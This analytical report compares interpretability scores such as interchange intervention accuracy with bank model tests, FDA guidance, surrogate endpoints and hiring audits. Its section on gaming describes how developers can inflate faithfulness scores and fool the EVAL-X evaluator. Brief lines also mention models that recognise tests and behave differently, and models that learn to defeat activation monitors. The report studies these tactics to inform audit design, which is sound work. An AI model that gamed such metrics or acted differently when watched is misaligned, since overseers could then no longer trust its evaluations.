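The Basel Committee tests one-day forecasts because a trading bank's positions change a great deal over longer periods, which would make the actual result a poor check on the original forecast. But the bank's capital requirement is based on losses over those longer periods, so passing the test supports the capital calculation only indirectly.

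An auditor could calculate similar error rates for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), such as how often a network with a true IIA of 0.90 would pass a test that requires 0.95. But those rates would apply only to the score, and a high score can be misleading, as it was for the carry variable in Llama. Bank supervisors have less of this problem because the frequency of large losses is close to what they want to know.

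### Two accounts of the same day's profit

Another Basel test looks more like a test of an explanation. A bank normally values its trades with two systems. The trading desk's system includes every detail needed to price each contract. The risk model is simpler because it has to estimate losses across thousands of possible market movements. It may use one interest rate where the desk uses several, or leave out a factor that affects only a few contracts.

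The profit-and-loss attribution test checks whether these simplifications matter. Each day, the bank calculates how much the positions it held the previous evening have changed in value, once with the desk's pricing system and once with the risk model. After 250 days, it compares the two series.

One measure is Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the days from worst to best. The bank gives each day a rank in each series, then calculates

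*r* = cov(*R*_desk, *R*_risk) / [σ(*R*_desk) × σ(*R*_risk)],

where *R* stands for the ranks, cov for their covariance and σ for their standard deviation. The result is 1 if both systems put the days in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The other measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or KS. For any amount *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of days on which the profit was *x* or less. Then

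KS = max |*F*_desk(*x*) − *F*_risk(*x*)|,

taken over all values of *x*. If the desk's system shows a loss of more than €1 million on 50 of the 250 days and the risk model shows one on only 25, the shares are 0.20 and 0.10, so KS is at least 0.10.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | below 0.09 | The desk may use the internal model |
| Amber | any other result | any other result | The desk may use it but must hold extra capital |
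| Red | below 0.70 | above 0.12 | The desk must use a standard formula |

A desk must meet both conditions to be green, and either condition is enough to make it red.

Each measure catches an error that the other misses. If the risk model's figures were half of every actual gain and loss, the order of the days would be unchanged and the correlation would be a perfect 1.00, but for profits that follow a bell curve, KS would be about 0.16, well inside the red zone. If the risk model instead produced the right set of profits on the wrong days, KS would be a perfect 0, but the correlation would be close to 0.

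Smaller errors can pass. A risk model that reported 80 percent of every gain and loss would have a correlation of 1.00 and a KS of about 0.05, which is green. If its loss forecasts were also 20 percent too small, they would cover about 97 percent of days instead of 99 percent. For a whole bank, counting exceptions would probably reveal this error, since a model with 97 percent coverage has only a 12.8 percent chance of reaching the green zone. The limit for a single desk is looser. A desk loses its permission after more than 12 exceptions to the 99 percent forecast in a year, and a desk with 97 percent coverage would have a 96 percent chance of staying within that limit.

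The Basel Committee also gives p-values for the KS thresholds. Two independent sets of 250 results from the same distribution would differ by at least 0.09 about 26 percent of the time, and by at least 0.12 about 5.5 percent of the time. These are not the test's error rates, because the two systems value the same positions on the same days, so their results are not independent. The Basel text has no table showing how often the attribution test would pass a poor risk model.

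### How far the test resembles a faithfulness score

The attribution test compares a full system with a simplified version of it, much as circuit faithfulness compares a model with one of its circuits. Both tests produce a number that indicates whether the omitted parts matter. Basel has set pass marks for the attribution test, but no regulator has set them for circuit faithfulness.

But the bank's engineers built both systems and know which market factors each one includes, while an interpretability researcher has to discover or guess what the network computes. The bank's two systems also express their results in the same currency, so comparing them doesn't require an alignment map, which could do part of the computation itself.

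If the bank's two systems take prices from different suppliers or at different times of day, the bank may give the risk model the desk's data before the comparison, provided that it documents the change and measures the effect on the test. It may not change the desk's data to match the risk model, or use the adjustment to remove differences in how the systems value the trades, since the test is meant to detect those differences. An auditor of an AI model could similarly ask for test results with and without each adjustment the developer made.

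The attribution test also provides less evidence about mechanism than its name suggests. It compares two systems' final results under whatever market conditions occurred, without changing anything inside either system. The two systems could reach the same profits by different calculations. IIA also compares only final outputs, but after changing an internal value.

Another check in the Basel guidance is closer to an intervention. Supervisors may ask a bank to put the factors from its risk model into the desk's pricing system and see whether the system recovers the assets' actual prices. This tests whether the risk model's simplified factors carry the information the pricing system needs. If the recovered prices are far from the actual ones, the supervisor may decide that the bank cannot model the relevant factor. The guidance does not specify a threshold for this difference.

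A trading desk that fails the attribution test can keep trading, but it has to calculate its capital with a standard formula that usually requires more of it. The desk can return to its own model once it is in the green zone and has met the limit on exceptions for a year. Rejecting some sound models is acceptable when there is a safe default. A hospital might likewise be able to return to an older triage system, but no standard formula can replace a general-purpose language model.

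### Where the attribution test applies

The attribution test belongs to a set of market risk standards that the Basel Committee adopted in January 2016 and finished revising in January 2019. Countries first agreed to apply the standards by 2022, then by 2023. As of late 2026, the test still has little direct effect on capital in the largest Western markets.

The EU postponed the standards twice and then weakened the test. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) made the test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, with no direct effect on how much capital a bank needs. The Commission said that several desks had struggled to pass, even where the failures might not reflect faults in their models. It also wanted to keep European banks competitive with banks in countries that had relaxed the test. The change applies from 1 January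 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026).

The UK plans to apply the rules for internal models from 2028. The Bank of England has proposed extending the test's monitoring-only period from one year to three. According to Financial Institutions News' *PRA consults on final Basel 3.1 element*, the regulator wants to gather data and confirm the calibration before the test can affect capital.

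American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 with no clear starting date. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposal would require a desk to pass quarterly tests, including the attribution test, before using an internal model. The Commission lists Canada and Japan among the countries that have already adopted the wider standards. It adds that some countries, which it does not name, use the attribution test only for monitoring for now.

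Hedging may be one reason reasonable models fail. Suppose a desk holds bonds and an offsetting contract. Each typically gains or loses €1 million a day, but together they gain or lose only €50,000. If the risk model's valuation of the bonds is typically wrong by €50,000, the error is only 5 percent of the bonds' movement but as large as the desk's typical net gain or loss. If the errors are independent of the desk's net result and both follow bell curves, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.69, just inside the red zone. Whether this is a fault in the model depends on whether the supervisor cares more about the individual positions or the net result.

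Circuit faithfulness can have the same problem. If ablating every component barely changes the model's score, a minor error in the circuit can change the faithfulness score a lot. A regulator considering a minimum faithfulness score could follow the British approach and collect scores for several years before attaching any penalty to them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders also have to explain individual decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low is not enough. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Unlike SR 26-2, this duty is binding, and it has no exception for complex models.

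The commentary suggests two ways to find the main reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. In the following invented example, an applicant needs 150 points and has 120.

| Factor | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
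|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Existing debts | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 32 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for payment history when compared with people who just passed, but 18 points for debts when compared with all applicants. Both reasons accurately describe the same refusal, but they would lead the applicant to try to improve different things.

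A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to the score. Many of these tools compare the applicant with a reference case, and changing the reference can change the main reason, as it does in the table. Inputs can also act together. If a network gives a failing score only to applicants who have both large debts and a new job, changing either fact would reverse the decision, so no calculation can show that one of them was the real reason.

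The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but it sets no numerical test of similarity. Regulation B therefore requires accurate reasons but sets no minimum score for the tool that produces them. A lender could test a tool by changing the factors it names and checking whether the decision changes. Zhong and colleagues' experiments somewhat support tools that estimate each input's effect on a decision, but the investigator in those experiments was predicting decisions, not explaining a refusal to the applicant.

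## How medical regulators weigh mechanism against outcomes

A company testing a heart drug may wait years to learn whether patients live longer, so medical regulators have had to decide when evidence about an intermediate step can substitute for evidence about the outcome. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) raises the same problem because it measures a step inside the model, not the harm a regulator wants to prevent.

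### The question, the use and the risk

Companies seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a medical device sometimes support their application with a simulation, such as a model of how a heart valve bends under pressure. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains how to show that such a model is credible. It recommends ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks the model's results against the real world.

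This guidance covers "mechanistic" models, meaning those whose equations engineers wrote from known physics or biology. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. Finding a circuit in a trained network does not make the network a mechanistic model in this sense.

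The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) applies the standard's basic ideas to AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It sets out seven steps. The company first states the question it wants to answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering that question and what other evidence the company will rely on. Next it rates the risk before planning the tests. The last three steps are to carry out the plan, report the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

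The risk rating combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the draft's examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home after a dose. The model would be the only basis for this decision, and a mistake could leave someone without treatment during a severe reaction, so the risk is high. In the other example, an AI system checks images of vials of Drug B for the right amount of liquid. A wrong amount could also harm patients, but the factory separately measures a sample from every batch, which reduces the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

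The draft calls for stricter pass marks and more documentation when the risk is higher, but it doesn't set the pass marks. If the evidence falls short, the company can bring in other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or narrow or abandon the use.

An auditor could rate internal evidence in the same way, rather than setting a single minimum IIA for every use. A lender might submit an IIA of 0.95 alongside ten thousand output tests, in which case the score would have little influence on the conclusion. If a developer submitted the same score as its main evidence that a model has no hidden objective, the score would have much more influence and the consequences of a mistake would be serious. The auditor should then want much stronger evidence that the developer is interpreting the score correctly.

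The drug guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from a law firm. Turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI work uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

### How much explanation the FDA wants

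In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that people may find it hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions. It therefore recommends "methodological transparency", which mostly means describing how the company built the model, including its inputs, architecture and training data. The FDA also recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, on test data independent of the development data, such as data from a different clinical trial or health system. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The draft's recommendations do not include providing a circuit, a probe or any other account of what the network computes.

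The FDA seems to be treating devices that use generative AI similarly. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper bases its approach on how doctors are trained and licensed (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and the company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions.

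Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for the benchmarks, such as recognising emergencies and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. It also lists five ways to confirm the results, one of which is to run the device on real cases while hiding its answers from the staff treating the patients. The benchmarks and the confirmation methods all test behaviour. Developers of the underlying language models could also voluntarily give the FDA confidential details of the models' architecture and training data.

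Regulators still discuss explanation. According to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, an FDA paper suggests that new qualitative methods could help describe a generative model's transparency and explainability. American law also gives explanation one formal role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That basis could be a clinical guideline and the patient's test results, so the software's maker does not have to describe the model's activations.

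The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours the idea, partly because it would save those companies money. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The evidence would still come from outcomes, but it would arrive later. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

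### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a regulator accepts in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure is the standard example. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but many trials of several kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A company can therefore get approval for a new blood pressure drug without first showing that the drug prevents strokes.

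It is not enough for the measurement to predict the outcome in untreated patients. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about their outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A single trial can rarely rule out every such route, so statisticians also compare trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

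For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. In 2008 it approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011.

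### The arrhythmia trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are at greater risk of sudden death. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect these drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation in patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. By March 1989 the researchers had recruited 2,309 people. They tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. In 1,727 patients a drug suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo. They had confirmed the effect on the intermediate step before they began comparing deaths.

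Two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, turned out to be dangerous. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

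That is about one extra death for every 22 patients who took a drug. The researchers stopped this part of the trial.

A smaller trial could easily have missed the danger. With 100 patients in each group, the same death rates would typically have produced about eight deaths on the drugs and three on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Milder warning signs would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, heart failure and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were no more common on the drugs than on placebo in the final analysis (*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1991). The researchers still did not know why the drugs killed people. Some of the excess deaths were from shock after another heart attack rather than from arrhythmia.

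Philosophers disagree about the lesson. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* attributes to Howick the usual reading, that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence for choosing treatments. It also reports Holman's objection that the case is an example of massive sponsorship bias from the drug industry's influence and gives too little reason to prefer one kind of evidence in general. Holman has a point, since one failed inference cannot discredit all reasoning from mechanisms. But the trial is good evidence that a treatment can change an intermediate step as intended and make the outcome worse.

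Doctors may also have applied the result too broadly. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A regulator that had linked IIA to safety in credit models would likewise need new evidence before relying on IIA for medical models.

### The same gap in a test of IIA

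Suppose the supplier of a hospital triage system proposes a simple account of how its network handles heart attacks, in which the network detects chest pain or an abnormal heart tracing and puts any patient with either in the top urgency class. When the supplier swaps these internal variables between patients, the ranking changes as predicted in 98 percent of cases, which seems a reassuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

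Suppose 200 heart attack patients arrive, and 30 of them have only nausea and back pain. The network ranks all 30 too low, as the proposed algorithm would. The system therefore puts 85 percent of the heart attack patients in the top class, not the 95 percent its supplier claimed. The IIA is still 0.98, because the swaps tested whether the ranking follows the variables and could not test whether a system that relies on those variables catches heart attacks.

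| | Arrhythmia trial | Triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | Extra heartbeats | Internal variables for chest pain and an abnormal tracing |
| What the researchers confirmed | The drugs suppress the extra beats | Changing the variables changes the ranking as predicted |
| What they still had to show | Patients on the drugs die less often | The system misses few heart attacks |

The parallel is closer still if the supplier tries to fix the problem by changing the network's internals. It might strengthen the heart attack signal so that weaker symptoms count. More heart attack patients would reach the top class, but patients with sepsis could end up waiting longer behind them. In both cases,

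total effect on harm = effect through the intended variable + effect through every other route.

The heart recordings confirmed only the first link in the first term, but the number of deaths depended on the sum of the terms. AI researchers have seen similar side effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often generated confessions to faults they did not have.

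IIA is weaker evidence than the heart recordings in one respect. Nobody doubted that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but a high IIA can come from a variable the network does not use, as apparently happened with the carry in Llama.

### What a validation study would measure

To justify IIA as a surrogate, researchers would have to show that models with higher scores later fail less often. They would choose one use, such as triage, and one type of failure. They would fix the algorithm, the kind of alignment map and the distribution of swaps, and then score several dozen models before anyone used them. Reviewers who did not know the scores would count the failures that followed.

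IIA would also have to add something to ordinary tests. A good model might score well on both, in which case the auditor could skip the internal measurement. The researchers could fit

log(failure rate) = *a* + *b* × IIA + *c* × test accuracy

and check whether *b* is clearly negative. If it is, a higher IIA predicts fewer failures even among models with the same test accuracy.

In such a study, each model counts as one observation, however many swaps the researchers run on it. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation between IIA and failures, they would need about 29 models if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. Even a clear correlation would not show that raising IIA reduces failures, just as the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death did not show, before the trial, that suppressing the heartbeats would prevent deaths. To test this, the researchers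 would have to modify some models to raise IIA, leave comparable models alone, and see whether failures fall.

No published study appears to have done either. Huang and colleagues probably came closest, finding that a model's internal variables helped predict how well it would do on new versions of a task. That is encouraging, but a new version of a known task is much easier to study than a failure in use.

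### The case for outcomes alone

Some writers on medical AI think regulators should not ask for explanations. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so London prefers careful tests of accuracy in a well-defined use. Insisting on an explainable model could harm patients if a less explainable one is more accurate.

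Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They mainly criticize explanations of individual decisions. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight the area where a radiologist would look for pneumonia, but it does not show whether the model responded to the pneumonia or to something else in the same place. They instead recommend thorough validation, including on data from outside the setting where the model was developed.

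The arrhythmia trial supports this position well, because doctors learned the right answer about two drugs from it without any explanation of the deaths. For a triage system or a credit model whose ordinary errors are fairly common and easy to recognise, a good outcome study is probably more useful than any internal score now available.

But the trial worked because deaths were common enough to count. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one such death. Regulators deal with rare side effects by collecting reports after approval, which works if somebody notices the harm and there is time to withdraw the drug. A security hole that a coding assistant inserts might go unnoticed for years, and a regulator could not wait for a catastrophe as the first evidence of harm.

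London's examples also don't cover concealment. A model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, whereas aspirin works the same way inside and outside a trial.

This reply shows that outcome tests can be insufficient, but not that internal evidence can replace them. Researchers can validate a surrogate only by comparing it with enough cases of the harm, and they have very few cases of rare or concealed harms. Planted faults can supply some cases, though they may be easier to detect than natural ones. Accelerated approval helps little, because it depends on researchers being able to observe the outcome in a later study.

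Lan and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could learn from GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. GRADE lowers the rating of indirect evidence, including evidence from surrogates. By that standard, IIA is indirect evidence that a model will not cause harm. It is much more direct evidence for a claim about the system's general logic, because an auditor only needs to establish whether the network follows the stated procedure and does not need to link the score to any later event.

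## How developers could game an internal metric

Once a regulator approves models based on a score, developers have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim for it. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.95 is less informative in an application that would have failed at 0.94 than in a research paper, where no approval depends on the result.

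A developer could raise its score by running many analyses and filing the best one, by picking an easy claim or easy test data, or by training the model to score well. It could do any of these without reporting a false number.

### Filing the best of many analyses

About 48 percent of the analyses Mahale ran on GPT-2 Small placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, 44 percent in the late layers and 8 percent in the middle. A developer who ran five of these analyses, chosen at random, would have about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one "early" and one "late" result, and could file whichever suited the application without showing the regulator the other.

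Developers can also raise a score by choosing which analysis to report. Suppose a regulator requires a score of 0.85, and defensible analyses of the same circuit give scores that average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Analyses run | Typical best score | Chance that the best reaches 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.93 | over 99.9% |

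These figures assume that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, in which case the best of 20 is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the average. Scores from real analyses of one model are probably correlated, which reduces the gain. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, the best of 20 scores is typically about 0.87, which would still pass.

Retesting the winning result on new inputs would not correct for a lenient method, because the method would be just as lenient the second time. In Mahale's study, a developer whose circuit failed on sufficiency could have switched to comprehensiveness, under which almost every analysis found an acceptable circuit.

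Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a metric. *CAuSE* introduces a method for generating written explanations of a classifier's decisions. It redesigned an existing faithfulness metric to suit inputs that combine images and text, and its method then beat the others on the new version. In an audit, someone other than the developer should probably make that kind of change.

### Picking an easy claim or an easy test

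The mix of swaps in a test can affect the score as much as the model does. Suppose an alignment map gives the predicted output on half of the swaps that should change the answer and on all of the swaps that shouldn't. Its IIA is 0.80 if 40 percent of the test swaps should change the answer, but 0.95 if only 10 percent should.

A developer could also file a claim that is hard to get wrong. Under Mahale's filing rule, a developer who reported only circuits with 5,000 connections would have passed with perfect agreement, even if those circuits were random.

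### Inflating a score without changing the explanation

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can build a model to score well whatever explanation comes with it. The main example was a model that judges whether a film review is positive. Its explanations were highlighted words, scored on sufficiency and comprehensiveness as applied to words instead of circuits. If deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence in "positive" from 0.7 to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

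Reviews with words missing look different from ordinary reviews, so Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to recognise whether an input was a complete review, the highlighted words alone, or the review with those words deleted. The system passed complete reviews to the original model as usual. When the highlighted words were missing, it set its confidence in the original answer to zero. In the example above, this raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible.

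| How the highlighted words were chosen | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The model's accuracy on complete reviews did not change, and neither did the highlighted words. Randomly chosen words, which explain nothing, scored 0.65 after the inflation, while the best uninflated score was 0.38. The method also worked on four other datasets, although accuracy fell by up to 1.5 points on two of them.

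Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric that other researchers had designed to resist gaming. In EVAL-X, a separate evaluator model tries to predict the right answer from the highlighted words alone. This is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted answer in the training data, without looking at how the model had reached it. The evaluator was right 83.7 percent of the time, close enough to the model's own 92.5 percent to avoid suspicion. They also trained copies of the evaluator and chose words that fooled the copies. With explanations of 50 words or more, this also fooled the real evaluator, so keeping its weights secret would not have prevented the gaming.

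Hsia and colleagues experimented with highlighted words and did not test circuit scores or IIA. Those metrics may have a similar weakness, because ablations and swaps can also put a network into states that no ordinary input produces. Mahale, who used sufficiency and comprehensiveness three years later, cites the study as one reason for reporting separately how many analyses failed under each metric.

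Hsia and colleagues do not object to optimising a metric. To reduce errors on a well-known image recognition benchmark, competing researchers had to make real advances in computer vision. A metric is safe to aim at if the easiest way to raise it is to make the improvement it is supposed to measure.

### Training a network to follow the algorithm

It is harder to say whether IIA is safe to aim at in this sense. Developers can train for it directly with interchange intervention training, a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The researcher decides in advance which neurons should hold each variable, makes swaps during training, and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the algorithm's. This differs from distributed alignment search, where the researcher looks for the variables in a fixed network. Geiger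 and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero, the causal abstraction holds.

The smallest example is a network that computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons. It answers all four inputs correctly, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.81. A single training step raises this to 1.00 without changing the network's answers to the four inputs. The step hardly changes the weights. Each neuron is supposed to hold one input but also gives the other a weight of 0.05, which stays the same after the step. The step mainly widens the network's margin around its threshold, so that this small weight no longer changes the output after a swap.

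A larger experiment shows more clearly how a high score can mislead. The input is four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images, but they did in the test images.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, new positions | IIA, familiar images | IIA, new positions |
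|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.888 | 0.206 |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by moving digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 0.989 | 0.920 |
| Swaps within each position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.169 |
| Swaps within and between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 0.990 | 0.949 |

The network trained on swaps within each position had the highest IIA on familiar images, but it failed almost completely when digits appeared in new places. An auditor who saw only the results on familiar images would have preferred it to the network that had learned something close to the general rule. Some of the second network's advantage presumably came from swaps between positions, which exposed it to digits in new places, as the extra images did.

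Training of this kind can still make a model easier for a regulator to audit if the model really follows the documented procedure it was designed to follow. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a network trained on extra examples gave perfect answers but had very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while interchange intervention training gave nearly perfect results on both. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to build a known causal structure into models for people with type 1 diabetes.

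To find out whether the network really uses the proposed algorithm, an auditor would first need the training records. If the developer trained on the metric, the reported IIA is close to a score on training data, even if the particular pairs are new. The auditor should then ask for kinds of input and swap that the training did not include, and check whether the algorithm predicts the network's mistakes on them. Removing the variable should also damage the network's ordinary answers, but removing the supposed carry in Llama barely affected them. Rival algorithms should score clearly lower on the finished network. Even a model that passed all these checks on one task could behave quite differently on others. Models can also learn to defeat monitors that read their activations, so a monitor that worked in the past may stop working.

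### How banks responded to model-based rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans in Germany to measure how banks responded after new rules in 2007 let them use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they needed. A lower estimate meant a lower requirement. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, the 45 that adopted this approach held about half the loans.

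These banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not for others. Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. Each estimate was supposed to predict the firm's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital. For example, if one bank put a firm's risk at 0.40 percent, another that stood to gain from a low figure might put it at 0.30 percent.

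The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with low risk estimates, which suggests that they knew the real risk. They underestimated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for these loans if the rules had used actual default rates.

Supervisors had approved all of these models, and a bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years before approval. The problem was greater in new loans, so banks were not simply lowering their existing estimates when a loan came under the new rules. Loans issued in the year after the reform defaulted more often, relative to their estimates, than those issued in the year before. The models seem to have become less accurate once banks had a reason to prefer low estimates. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's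 law and say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found something similar in the trading forecasts that Basel tests by counting exceptions. The data cover 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. A low forecast immediately benefits a bank that is short of capital, while any penalty comes later, if at all.

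The financial crisis could have both reduced banks' capital and made their models worse, so Begley and colleagues control for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter and for lasting differences between banks. They also compare banks just below and just above five exceptions in a year, the point at which the penalty begins. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly at that point, but a bank that has already incurred the penalty has less incentive to avoid another exception.

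### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require companies to publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and publish a summary.

The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The law sets no minimum, but federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so publishing one that low could lead to a lawsuit.

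Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices the law requires for applicants. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing favourable audits and withholding others.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give some evidence that employers don't withhold every bad result. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, and 53 percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. But they found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, so the published results may still be unrepresentative.

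The published audits also show how much freedom remains within a simple metric. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found several consequences:

- Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores. With enough applicants, this produces ratios near 1 however biased the tool is.
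- Employers may share an audit that pools their data, so an employer can publish one that contains little or no data from its own hiring.
- In 54 percent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which means that the auditor had not compared every group with the most selected one. If three groups have selection rates of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.36, the lowest ratio is 0.72. Comparing the third group with the second instead gives 0.90.
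- In 83 percent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If 20 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, the true ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00.

Gerchick and colleagues attribute the ratios above 1 mostly to different readings of the rules. Gaming and honest confusion can look the same in a published audit, which makes enforcement hard.

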